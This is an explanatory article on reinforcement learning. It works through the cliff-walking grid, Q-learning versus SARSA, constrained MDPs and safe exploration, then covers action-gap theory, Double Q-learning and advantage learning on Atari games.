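# Correct action ranking and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

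## Action values, exploration and safety, shown on a grid with a cliff

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent must judge its actions from the rewards alone, and an action can raise or lower the reward many steps later. Many methods therefore estimate how much reward will follow each action in the long run, and the agent acts by comparing the estimates.

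The agent chooses well in that comparison if the best action has the highest estimate, even when every estimate is far from the true value. Safety usually requires more than a correct ranking. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of them may break a robot or hurt somebody. To decide whether an action is safe enough to try, a designer normally sets a limit and compares the estimated risk with it, so the size of the estimate matters as well as its rank.

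### The grid and its values

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff-walking example is small enough to work out by hand. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. *QnRL* (2026), a study of quantum reinforcement learning, numbers both from zero, starting at the top left. In the bottom row, the agent starts at [3,0], the cliff runs from [3,1] to [3,10], and the goal is at [3,11]. The agent can move up, right, down or left, one cell at a time, and stays where it is if it moves against the outer wall.

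Every ordinary step brings a reward of −1. A step into the cliff brings −100 and returns the agent to the start, but the episode (one attempt to reach the goal) continues. *Agent2World* (2025), a paper on generating symbolic models of environments, specifies these rules for a program. In its first usage scenario, the agent moves right from the start cell into the cliff at [3,1], receives −100 and returns to the start. The environment is deterministic, so the same move from the same cell always has the same effect. The shortest safe route goes up once, right eleven times and down once, for a total of 13 steps and a reward of −13.

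A problem of this kind, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy may always pick the same action in the same state, or it may give each action a probability. The agent's aim is the largest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards:

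G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It also shrinks distant harm. With γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth step from now counts as a loss of about 39 points instead of 100. The cliff example and all the numbers below use γ = 1, which means no discounting.

The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected return when the agent takes that action and follows a stated policy afterwards. It is written q_π(s, a), where π is the policy. On this grid, the values for perfect play afterwards can be found by counting steps. In cell [2,4], directly above the fourth cliff cell, moving right leaves seven more steps to the goal, so its value is −8. Moving up or left adds two steps to the route, so each has a value of −10. Moving down gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, 13 steps from the goal, so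 its value is −113.

The agent does not know these numbers at first, so it keeps estimates of them, here in a table with one entry for each cell and action. The agent never acts from the ten cliff cells or the goal, so the table needs 148 entries, four for each of the other 37 cells in the 48-cell grid. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. Researchers call any learned function that estimates values a critic.

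### Order and level

The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state, so its choice depends only on which estimate is highest. In cell [2,4], the true values are −8 for right, −10 for up and −113 for down. Adding 100 to each gives 92, 90 and −13. The first two values are impossible, since no route on this grid earns a positive reward, but right still ranks first and the agent still moves right. If instead only the estimate for right is wrong, and it is too low by 3, it falls to −11 and the agent moves up. This much smaller error changes the choice because it is larger than the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which is only 2 here.

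A greedy agent thus depends only on the order of the values within a state (the action ranking), whereas a safety rule that compares a value with a limit depends on the numbers themselves. Suppose a designer forbids every action with an estimated value below −100. With the true values, the rule blocks only the step down. Adding 100 to every value leaves the greedy choice unchanged but raises the value of the step down to −13, so the rule allows it. An error of 20 in that single entry, from −113 to −93, has the same effect, even though down still ranks last by a wide margin.

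The rule makes a false-safe error when it treats an unsafe action as safe, which can lead to a fall, and a false-unsafe error when it treats a safe action as unsafe, which can rule out the best action. Subtracting 100 from all the values in cell [2,4] makes the same rule block every move the agent has.

An equal error in all of a state's action values does not change their ranking, but it can change the ranking in a neighboring state, because the value of an action includes the value of the state it leads to. If the agent overestimates all four values in cell [1,4] by 100, it still chooses correctly there. But once learning has carried the error to [2,4], its estimate for moving up from that cell rises from −10 to 90, and up incorrectly ranks first. Noise also causes overestimates. When several estimates scatter around the same true value, the highest usually lies above it, so an agent that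 takes the maximum tends to overestimate the state's value even if each estimate is unbiased.

### Two ways of learning from a random step

An agent that always takes the greedy action may settle on the first route that works and miss a better one. The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks at random from all its actions with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the greedy one. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes each non-greedy action with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 and the greedy action with probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925.

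Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods, correct one entry of the table after every step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions available in s′. SARSA makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

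where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′. In both rules the bracket holds the difference between a new estimate, the reward plus the value of what follows, and the old one. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The name SARSA lists the ingredients of its update: state, action, reward, state, action.

The Q-learning and SARSA updates differ in only one term, the value of the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in that state, whatever the agent does there. This makes it off-policy, meaning that it estimates the values of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one. SARSA is on-policy because it uses the value of the action the agent takes, which is occasionally random under ε-greedy exploration.

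How much this matters near the cliff takes a short calculation. Let the table already hold the true values for perfect play, and let an agent with ε = 0.1 move right from [2,4] to [2,5]. The entries in [2,5] are −7 for right, −9 for up, −9 for left and −113 for down. Q-learning's new estimate for the move is −1 − 7 = −8, the same as before. SARSA's depends on what comes next. Nearly always the agent continues right, and the new estimate is again −8. One time in forty it steps down, and the new estimate is −114. Averaging over the agent's choices gives

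−1 + 0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−9 − 9 − 113) = −10.75.

The same sum for the other three moves fills the right-hand column below.

| Move from cell [2,4] | Value with perfect play afterwards | Value when the next choice is ε-greedy and play is perfect after that |
|---|---|---|
| right | −8 | −10.75 |
| up | −10 | −10.1 |
| left | −10 | −12.7 |
| down | −113 | −115.55 |

One round of averaging has reversed the ranking, so up now has a higher value than right, even though the grid has not changed. Further updates widen the difference because the cells further along the edge lose value in the same way.

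*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, with a fixed ε, SARSA converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy, whereas Q-learning learns the values of the optimal policy. If ε instead shrinks to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action, SARSA also converges to the optimal values. In an example from *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) with ε fixed at 0.3, the Q-learning agent learned to move right along the row directly above the cliff, while the SARSA agent learned to keep away from the cliff.

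### What the edge costs an agent that explores

On the 13-step path the agent passes above ten cliff cells, and at each one it has a 0.025 probability of taking a random step down. It gets past all ten with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, so it falls about 22% of the time. A random step right from the start cell also ends in the cliff, and including this eleventh chance raises the figure to 24%. With ε = 0.3, the agent would fall while passing the ten cells in 54% of crossings.

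The path one row higher takes 15 steps. An agent on it falls only if it steps down twice in a row. If the policy turns back up after the first step down, the probability of a fall is roughly 0.025² at each column, or 0.6% over all ten. The detour lowers the return by 2 points but reduces the expected penalties by more than 20. SARSA's ranking is therefore better for an agent that explores at this rate.

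Q-learning's ranking is also correct, provided the agent always takes the greedy action, but the agent collecting the data sometimes explores. In the standard run of the example, over 500 episodes with ε = 0.1, Q-learning found the values of the optimal path but earned less reward per episode than SARSA, because its agent kept exploring along the cliff edge and falling off. An action ranking is right or wrong only relative to the policy the agent follows afterwards, so a ranking that is right for an agent that always acts greedily can be dangerous for one that is still exploring.

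Q-learning accounts for risks in the environment but not for the agent's own exploration, because the maximum in its update assumes that exploration ends with the next step. If wind pushed the agent down in one step out of forty, the wind would be part of the environment. Its effects would appear in the rewards and next states from which both methods learn, so Q-learning too would move away from the edge.

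SARSA avoids the edge because falls reduce its reward, so it isn't a safety method either. The expected penalty for passing ten cliff cells is roughly 10 × ε/4 × 100 = 250ε points, while the detour loses 2 points. With ε below about 0.008, the edge is the better path even for an agent that accounts for its own exploration, and that agent runs up to a 2% risk of falling on every crossing to save two steps. The −100 penalty makes one fall count as much as 100 steps but doesn't limit the number of falls, so a designer who wants to cap them needs another method.

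### Costs and limits

The usual way is to take harm out of the reward and count it separately. A cost function gives each state and action a number, for example 1 for a step into the cliff and 0 for everything else. The cost value of an action is the expected sum of the costs that follow it. Like an ordinary action value, it depends on the later policy. In cell [2,4], the cost value of moving right is 0 if the agent then walks along the edge without exploring. If the agent explores with ε = 0.1, it has six more cliff cells to pass and falls before reaching the goal about 14% of the time, so the cost value is at least 0.14.

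A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts the reward and the cost into one problem. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. A problem with several kinds of harm has a cost function and a limit for each. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, a result the survey credits to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. For example, if always taking a fast, risky action would break the limit and always taking a slow, safe one would leave most of it unused, a suitable random mixture of the two can meet the limit exactly. Many algorithms look for such a policy by adding a penalty for cost, which they raise while the policy exceeds the limit and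 lower while it is below the limit.

When the problem sets a cost limit d, the size of an estimate matters again. Cost values of 0.14 and 0.02 show which of two actions is less risky, but whether either is acceptable depends on d. If d is 0.1 and a critic estimates 0.08 for the action whose true cost value is 0.14, the critic still ranks the two actions correctly but makes a false-safe error, because it places an action that exceeds the limit under it.

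### Three meanings of safe exploration

Safe exploration means trying actions in order to learn while keeping harm during learning within a stated limit. Researchers define this limit in at least three ways, and a method that satisfies one definition may be useless for another.

The strictest version allows no violations. Kushwaha and colleagues call this an instantaneous constraint because the cost must stay within its bound at every time step. A robot arm may be permanently damaged if its joints exceed their torque limit even once. An autonomous car must keep a minimum distance at all times, and a drone must stay inside its altitude corridor. On the grid, this constraint would rule out every step into the cliff from the first episode.

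An agent that starts with an empty table cannot meet that demand. Eleven moves on the grid lead into the cliff (down from each of the ten cells above it, and right from the start), and because each move has its own table entry, the agent learns about each one only by falling. Setting ε to zero does not solve this. If all entries begin at zero, an untried action has a higher value than those already tried, because every step has a negative reward, so even a purely greedy agent explores. In the cliff world of *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, the Q-learning agent with ε = 0 converged to an optimal policy. To avoid all eleven moves from the beginning, an agent needs information that does not come from its own falls, such as a map or a set of moves known to be safe.

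Many applications accept a small chance of violation. The designer picks a small number δ and requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation occurs. In an example from the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, a treatment-planning policy must keep the probability of a patient's death at or below δ. Such a requirement means little unless it states the period it covers. To keep the chance of even one fall at 5% over 500 episodes, an agent's chance of falling in any single episode can be only about 0.01%. ε-greedy exploration exceeds that limit on the first move from the start cell unless ε is below about 0.0004.

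The CMDP limits violations only on average, which is a much looser guarantee. With a limit of 0.1 falls per episode, an agent that falls fifty times in 500 episodes is within its limit, even if all fifty falls come in one stretch. When the cost counts events, a limit on the average also limits the probability, because the chance of at least one fall cannot exceed the expected number of falls. If the expected number over the whole of training is 0.05, a training run has no falls with probability at least 95%. But a limit on the probability does not limit the average, because a run in the remaining 5% may contain any number of falls.

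Averages also don't show how harm is distributed. A guaranteed loss of 2.5 points and a one-in-forty chance of losing 100 have the same expected value, so a ranking by expected value treats them as equal. *QnRL* uses the cliff grid partly because of the large penalty and the reset after a fall, since it models the whole distribution of returns, most of which a mean would leave out.

### During training and afterwards

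Each of these limits can apply to the agent while it learns or to the final policy. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as requiring the constraints to hold "during training and deployment".

On the cliff grid, Q-learning ranks actions correctly but doesn't explore safely. With ε = 0.1, a Q-learning agent on the edge path falls about 0.3 times per episode, three times the limit of 0.1. With exploration off, the same table produces a 13-step path with no falls, because nothing else on the grid is random. SARSA's agent falls far less often during training, but its final path is at least two steps longer than necessary. An engineer who trains in a simulator, where falls do no damage, has good reason to prefer Q-learning's ranking. On a real machine, the falls during training may matter more than the extra steps.

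Published scores do not always include the agent's falls during training. Researchers frequently train Q-learning agents with ε-greedy exploration and then test them with ε = 0, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* points out, or they lower ε to zero over several episodes. A score from a test with ε = 0 leaves out the training falls. Lowering ε gradually reduces the number of falls, but the agent still acts most randomly in the early episodes, when its estimates are least accurate.

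The safety of the finished policy depends on how closely the conditions of use match those of training. Q-learning's path along the edge is free of falls on a grid where every move succeeds. But on a machine that slips downwards in one step out of forty, a fault that the simulator did not have, the same policy falls on 22% of its crossings, as often as the agent that was still exploring.

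## Atari games: why the gap between the best and second-best action matters

An agent that plays Atari 2600 games usually chooses an action every four frames, or fifteen times a second. A single wrong move has little effect because the agent can correct it a moment later, so the best and second-best actions often have almost the same value. There are far too many possible screens to store these values in a table, so the agent estimates them with a neural network, whose errors can easily exceed such small gaps. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016) argued that the usual definition of an action value makes the gaps smaller than necessary, and changed the learning rule to widen them. Their argument builds on older results about how much errors in value estimates can reduce a greedy agent's performance.

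### How much a greedy agent can lose

Suppose that no estimated action value is wrong by more than η (eta). A greedy agent prefers a worse action b to the best action a only if b's estimate is at least as high as a's. The estimate for a can be at most η too low and the estimate for b at most η too high, so the true values differ by at most 2η. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and discounting the losses gives

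2η + γ·2η + γ²·2η + … = 2η / (1 − γ).

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved this bound by extending a 1987 result of Dimitri Bertsekas. For an agent that estimates the values of states and looks one step ahead, the bound is slightly lower, 2γη / (1 − γ), because the errors are discounted by one step. With γ = 0.99, either version allows a loss of about 200 times the largest error.

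*Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2022) uses a two-state example to show how an agent can lose that much. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to state 2 for a reward of 2. In state 2, it receives 2 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, both states are worth 20. Suppose the estimates are 21 for state 1 and 19 for state 2, so that η = 1. Staying then appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 21 = 19.9, and moving 2 + 0.9 × 19 = 19.1. The agent therefore stays at every step and collects 10 instead of 20. If staying gave a reward of only 0.21, the agent would still stay (19.11 against 19.1) and would lose 17.9, just under the bound of 18.

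In the first version, where the reward for staying is 1, halving the errors changes the estimates to 20.5 and 19.5. Staying then appears to be worth 19.45 and moving 19.55, so the agent moves and loses nothing, even though the bound has only fallen from 18 to 9. The worst case persists only if the gap shrinks along with the error, but Li points out that the gaps in a real problem are fixed.

The bound has two practical weaknesses. Computing η requires knowing the true values, although Singh and Yee show that η is at most the largest change one more update would make, divided by 1 − γ. They also warn that a small loss in discounted return can hide a complete failure. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal on the twentieth step adds only about 0.000002 to the value of the starting state, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses almost no discounted return.

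### Why the loss often falls faster than the error

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. In a state with two actions, the greedy choice can be wrong only if the action gap is at most 2η, and a single wrong choice then costs at most 2η. The loss therefore depends on how often the agent meets gaps that small. Farahmand's condition limits that frequency:

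P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ for every t > 0.

The probability refers to the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run, and the constants c and ζ (zeta) describe the problem. Gaps of exactly zero do not count, since either action is then correct. The larger ζ is, the rarer small gaps are. Multiplying the cost of a wrong choice by its frequency gives 2η × c(2η)^ζ, and a further factor C adds up the losses over all later steps:

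loss ≤ C·c·(2η)^(1+ζ).

If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, for example, then c = 0.1 and ζ = 1, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, the condition holds for any distribution of gaps, and the bound is proportional to the error, as in the classical result.

Farahmand compared the two rates on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. Over k rounds of value iteration, which updates every estimate in each round, the largest value error fell in proportion to 0.95^k and the greedy policy's loss fell roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At these rates, fifty rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to under 1%.

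The theorem covers only problems with two actions. Its factor C compares the states that any policy might reach with those that the optimal policy visits. If some policy reaches a state that the optimal one never visits, C is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the loss. That would happen on the cliff grid, where the shortest path uses 14 of the 48 cells and an exploring agent also enters others.

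The reasoning behind the theorem applies more widely. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) explain that a larger gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but less likely. They used this idea in a method that learns a policy as a classifier, a program that labels each state with an action. An ordinary classifier counts every wrong label equally, but theirs weights each mistake by the estimated difference in value, so it concentrates on the states where the choice matters. In cell [2,4] of the cliff grid, moving up instead of right would count as 2 and stepping down as 105. They found that the unweighted count can lead to surprisingly bad policies.

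### The maximum of noisy estimates

The bounds above take the errors as given, but Q-learning also adds an upward bias of its own by taking the maximum of noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large it is. Let n actions in the next state have the same true value, and let each estimate have an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −η and η. On average the highest estimate is then too high by

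η (n − 1) / (n + 1),

and the update passes this on, multiplied by γ. With five actions, the excess is two thirds of η. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2η, the excess disappears, because the highest estimate always belongs to that action and its own error averages zero. The bias is thus greatest in states with many equally good actions and absent in states with one clear winner.

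This unevenness damages the ranking one step earlier, as the overestimated cell [1,4] did on the cliff grid. Suppose an agent can move to state A, truly worth 10, or to state B, truly worth 8, with no reward on the way and γ = 1. If the agent overestimates every action value in B by 4, it still ranks the actions within B correctly, but B appears to be worth 12, so the agent goes there and loses 2 points. If it also overestimated the values in A by 4, it would compare 14 with 12 and choose A.

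Random errors alone can produce this case. If B has five actions, all truly worth 8, and their estimates err by up to 6 in either direction, the highest estimate in B averages 12. If A has one action worth 10 and the rest are worth less than −2, the highest estimate in A averages 10.

Bootstrapping, or updating one value estimate from another, passes errors in those values back from each state to the states before it. Where the agent must choose between actions that lead to different states, these errors can make it rank the actions incorrectly. To learn the right ranking in one state, the agent therefore needs roughly correct values for the states that follow, at least relative to one another.

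Thrun and Schwartz showed how small the errors may need to be when the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Values should rise along the best path to the goal, but with γ close to 1 neighboring values differ by very little, and the upward bias can exceed the difference. In the unfavorable case they analyzed, with a path of 60 steps and five actions, Q-learning is expected to fail unless the errors stay below 0.00943. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Learning failed completely at γ = 0.98 with the function approximator that worked best. A less successful one often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no return in the task could exceed 1.

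The bias is reversed when an agent estimates harm. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so an agent looking for the least harmful action will underestimate the harm.

### Double Q-learning and its deep versions

The overestimate arises because the same noisy numbers both choose the best next action and supply its value. An action may come first because of a lucky error, and that error then goes into the update. van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two tasks by keeping two tables, Q_A and Q_B. At each step the agent picks one of them at random and updates it. When it picks Q_A, the change is

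Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ],

where a* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to Q_A. Each table learns from different steps, so a lucky error in Q_A tells nothing about the error of the same action in Q_B. In state B above, where five actions are truly worth 8, the double estimate averages 8 instead of 12.

When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate a state, because Q_A sometimes picks an inferior action and Q_B then gives that action's lower value. If a state has one action worth 10 and one worth 2, and noise makes Q_A pick the worse one 30% of the time, the double estimate averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. One step earlier, the agent would then rank this state below a neighboring state worth 8. Van Hasselt proved that Q_A and Q_B still converge to the optimal values when the values are stored in tables and the agent visits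 every state and action enough times. But while the agent is learning, an underestimate can reverse the order of two actions as easily as an overestimate can.

Atari agents needed a version of Q-learning that works with neural networks. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It computes the value of the next state with a target network, an older copy of the main network refreshed at intervals, so that the training targets do not shift after every update. In DQN, the target network both chooses the best next action and supplies its value. In Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced a year later, the main network chooses the action and the target network supplies its value.

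Double DQN still trains only one set of values, and it uses an older copy of that set to evaluate the actions it chooses. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested agents that train two sets of values that learn from each other, as in van Hasselt's tables. One version uses two separate networks, and the other uses a single network with two output layers, called heads. They trained both versions and Double DQN on 57 Atari games, five times per game. To measure overestimation, they let the agents play almost greedily and compared the predicted values with the discounted returns the agents then received.

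Double DQN overestimated action values the most, the version with two heads overestimated them less, and the version with two networks mostly underestimated them. Both new versions scored higher than Double DQN across the 57 games. The two-head version had the best median score relative to human players, even though it overestimated more than the two-network version, which had the best mean. A few games can dominate the mean.

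The experiment therefore does not establish a simple relation between errors in the level of the value estimates and how well the agents play. The new agents also act on the average of their two estimates, and averaging reduces noise whether or not it removes bias. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the levels and the game scores, but not how often the agents ranked the best action first.

### The cake problem

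Double Q-learning reduces the errors without changing the true gaps. Bellemare and colleagues instead widened the gaps, so that the same errors would do less damage. They explained the idea with a small problem in which an agent has an endless supply of cake.

In the good state, the agent can eat cake or abstain. Abstaining brings no reward and leaves the agent where it is. Eating brings a reward of 1, but with probability ½ it sends the agent to a bad state that it can never leave. The value of the bad state is −2(1 + e)/γ, where e is a small positive number. If V is the value of the good state, then the value of eating is

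1 + γ [ ½V − ½ · 2(1 + e)/γ ] = (γ/2)V − e.

The best policy always abstains, so abstaining is worth V = 0. Eating the cake is worth −e, so the action gap is e. If the value estimates err in favor of eating by slightly more than e, the greedy agent eats.

The value −e describes an agent that eats once and abstains ever after. No fixed policy behaves like that. A greedy agent that wrongly prefers cake will eat again every time it finds itself back in the good state, and the value of doing so satisfies V = (γ/2)V − e, or

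V = −e / (1 − γ/2).

With γ = 0.9, this is about −1.8e. If the agent learned this value for eating the cake instead of −e, the gap would be about 1.8 times as wide. For e = 0.01, the gap would grow from 0.01 to about 0.018, so an error of 0.015 in favor of eating would reverse the ordinary ranking but not the new one.

The cake problem also shows that an action can lower the return only slightly, and so have a small action gap, even when it leads to a bad state. With e = 0.01, an agent that always eats gets a return only 0.018 lower than one that always abstains, because the rewards for eating almost make up for the bad state it is certain to reach. If that state stood for a broken robot, always eating would be certain to break the robot, while always abstaining never would. A separate value function for breakage would show a wide gap between the two actions.

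### A learning rule that widens the gap

To learn the larger gap, Bellemare and colleagues changed the operator, the rule that turns one complete set of estimates into the next. The standard Bellman operator adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Their consistent Bellman operator does the same unless the agent stays in the same state, in which case it uses the value of the action just taken, as if the agent would repeat it. On the cake problem, repeated updates with this rule give eating a value of −e / (1 − γ/2).

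On an Atari screen, exact repeats are too rare for this rule to do much. Bellemare and colleagues therefore looked for a wider family of rules that leave the best action on top. Let Q(x, a) be the present estimate for action a in state x, V(x) the highest estimate in that state, TQ the result of the standard update and T′Q the result of a new rule. Their Theorem 1 has two conditions, which must hold for some constant β (beta) of at least 0 and below 1:

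T′Q(x, a) ≤ TQ(x, a)

T′Q(x, a) ≥ TQ(x, a) − β [ V(x) − Q(x, a) ].

The new rule may lower an estimate by at most a fraction β of its distance to the highest estimate in the state, but may not raise it. Any such rule preserves optimality, meaning that the highest value in each state converges to the true optimal value and every inferior action stays below it. The gaps end up at least as large as the true ones. Two equally good actions may end up with different values, since the theorem guarantees the optimal value for only one of them.

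The rule that uses the full allowance is advantage learning, which Bellemare and colleagues adapted from a method that Leemon Baird proposed in 1999:

T′Q(x, a) = TQ(x, a) − β [ V(x) − Q(x, a) ].

The operator lowers the value of every action except the best one in a state by a fraction β of its distance from the best action's value. If the true gap is g, the widened gap G settles where G = g + βG, so G = g / (1 − β). With β = 0.9, the gap grows tenfold. The consistent operator follows the same formula, with β replaced by γ times the probability that the agent stays in the same state, which is 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 in the cake problem.

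The theorem assumes the agent can store every value exactly. A neural network can't do that, so the case for these rules on Atari depends on experiments.

### The bicycle and the 60 games

Bellemare and colleagues first tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle that the agent had to balance and steer to a goal one kilometer away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually took 50,000 steps or more. The agent stored values at a million grid points, ten along each of six measurements, and interpolated between them. This grid was coarse for the task, since each cell covered an angle of π/5 relative to the goal, while one step typically changed that angle by less than π/1000. As a result, most decisions fell between grid points, and the differences between actions were small.

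The early policies produced by the standard operator circled the goal forever. The consistent operator needed fewer rounds of updates to produce policies that balanced the bicycle and reached the goal. Its advantage was larger on a grid with only eight points per measurement, which fits the idea that wide gaps matter most when the approximation is poor.

The Atari tests used DQN with only its learning rule replaced. β was tuned on five games before training on 55 more, with ten runs per game. In a quarter of the frames, the game repeated the previous action instead of using the agent's choice. After 100 million frames of training, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 of the 60 games and significantly worse on one. At the 99% confidence level used, chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference in 60 comparisons on average. A variant that also favors repeating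 the last action did better than DQN on 35 games and worse on one.

In the original DQN setting, with 200 million frames, advantage learning improved on DQN by a modest median of 8.4% across games. The mean improvement was higher, at 27.0%, because a few games had large gains.

The experiments date from 2015. Nagarajan and colleagues note that researchers have since substantially improved DQN, the baseline, just by changing its loss function and its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. The percentages from 2015 may not carry over to the stronger version.

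The scores also don't isolate the effect of the gap. In one episode of *Space Invaders* that Bellemare and colleagues examined, advantage learning produced much wider gaps than DQN, but also lower and more realistic values. They suspected that the wider gaps reduced the upward bias in the values, which agrees with Thrun and Schwartz's result that this bias is greatest when action values are close together. The agent may have played better because errors reversed fewer of its choices, because fewer errors in the overall level of the values spread between states, or both.

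### Uneven gaps

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the belief that small gaps are themselves the problem. It was a common explanation for why agents with function approximation do badly when γ is low. They used a chain of 50 states in which moving left was always best, whatever the discount factor. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration played no part, and counted a policy as successful only if it moved left everywhere. With a table, the agent succeeded at every discount factor. When neighboring states shared features, so that an update in one state also changed the values in others, performance collapsed once γ fell below some threshold.

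Experiments by Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that small gaps do not cause poor performance. They multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times as wide, but performance hardly changed. They also added rewards that raised every action value by 100, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and found no significant difference in performance.

They proposed that the trouble arises because the size of the gap varies greatly between states. A simplified chain, in which every move succeeds and the only reward is 1 for reaching the left end, shows why this is plausible. With γ = 0.5, the gap is 0.75 next to the end but only about 0.0007 ten states further away. An error of 0.01 is harmless next to the end but far larger than the gap in the distant state, and shared features spread errors between the two. With γ = 0.99, the corresponding gaps are 0.020 and 0.018.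 The largest gap is now much smaller, but all the gaps are nearly equal, so an approximator that is accurate enough for one state is accurate enough for the rest.

Van Seijen and colleagues' remedy, logarithmic Q-learning, stores roughly the logarithm of each value. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so on the simplified chain the gaps between the best and second-best action become almost identical across states. The ranking of the actions stays the same. They report that agents using this method performed much better at low discount factors than before, which supports their explanation.

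The result corrects a crude version of the claim about action gaps but doesn't contradict Farahmand's theorem. Whether the greedy choice is right depends on how large the gaps are relative to the approximation errors, and multiplying all rewards by 100 scales both equally. Advantage learning, by contrast, widens the gaps without changing the highest value in each state. But it multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, so it does not make them more even.

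### Widening the gap around the wrong action

A rule that lowers the estimates of all actions except the one currently ranked highest does harm when that ranking is wrong. Suppose the best action has an estimate of 6 and an inferior one has 8. With β = 0.9, advantage learning subtracts a further 0.9 × (8 − 6) = 1.8 from the next estimate for the best action. Bellemare and colleagues knew that this could happen. Their theorem guarantees that the best action will eventually have the highest estimate, but not how soon.

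Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, worked out the price. After K rounds of advantage learning, the loss of the greedy policy is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × [ 2γ^K V_max + β Σ γ^(K−k−1) D_k ],

where the sum runs over the rounds k from 0 to K − 1, V_max is a limit on the size of any value, and D_k is the largest amount by which the best action's estimate falls short of the top estimate in its state after k rounds. Without the widening, β is 0 and the sum disappears. With it, every round in which the agent prefers a wrong action somewhere adds to the bound, and recent rounds count the most.

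They demonstrated the delay on a chain of 11 states, where a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the right half of the chain and −1 in the left half, except in the leftmost state, where the reward is 3. The best policy always moves left, but the nearby rewards on the right make moving right look better at first. After ten rounds of advantage learning, the greedy policy still moved right in seven of the 11 states.

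Clipped advantage learning, the rule Zhang and colleagues propose, widens the gap between the highest action value estimate and a lower one only while the two are close. It measures both estimates from a lower limit on the values, and reverts to the standard update when the lower estimate is less than a set fraction of the highest.

| Rule | Rounds until the policy was optimal | Mean action gap after convergence |
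|---|---|---|
| Standard Bellman operator | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

The chain test could show only the harm from a wider gap, because its updates used a perfect model of the environment and stored values in a table, leaving no estimation errors for the gap to protect against. On Atari, where these errors are large, the benefit usually outweighed the harm in the 2015 experiments. A wider gap is more likely to harm an agent that has explored little, since that agent is more likely to prefer a wrong action in the first place.

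Zhang and colleagues cite a different explanation for why advantage learning helps. In 2020, Nino Vieillard, Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist showed that the rule implicitly penalizes changing the policy too much from one round to the next. On that view, part of the benefit comes from steadier learning rather than from the final size of the gap between the best and second-best actions.

### Widened values and safety limits

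An agent that uses advantage learning doesn't learn correct values for inferior actions, whereas critics trained only on the order of actions can have incorrect values for all of them. On Zhang and colleagues' chain, a wrong step loses 1.65 points on average, but the learned values put the loss at 163.33. This error harms a safety rule that compares the values with a limit, but not a greedy agent.

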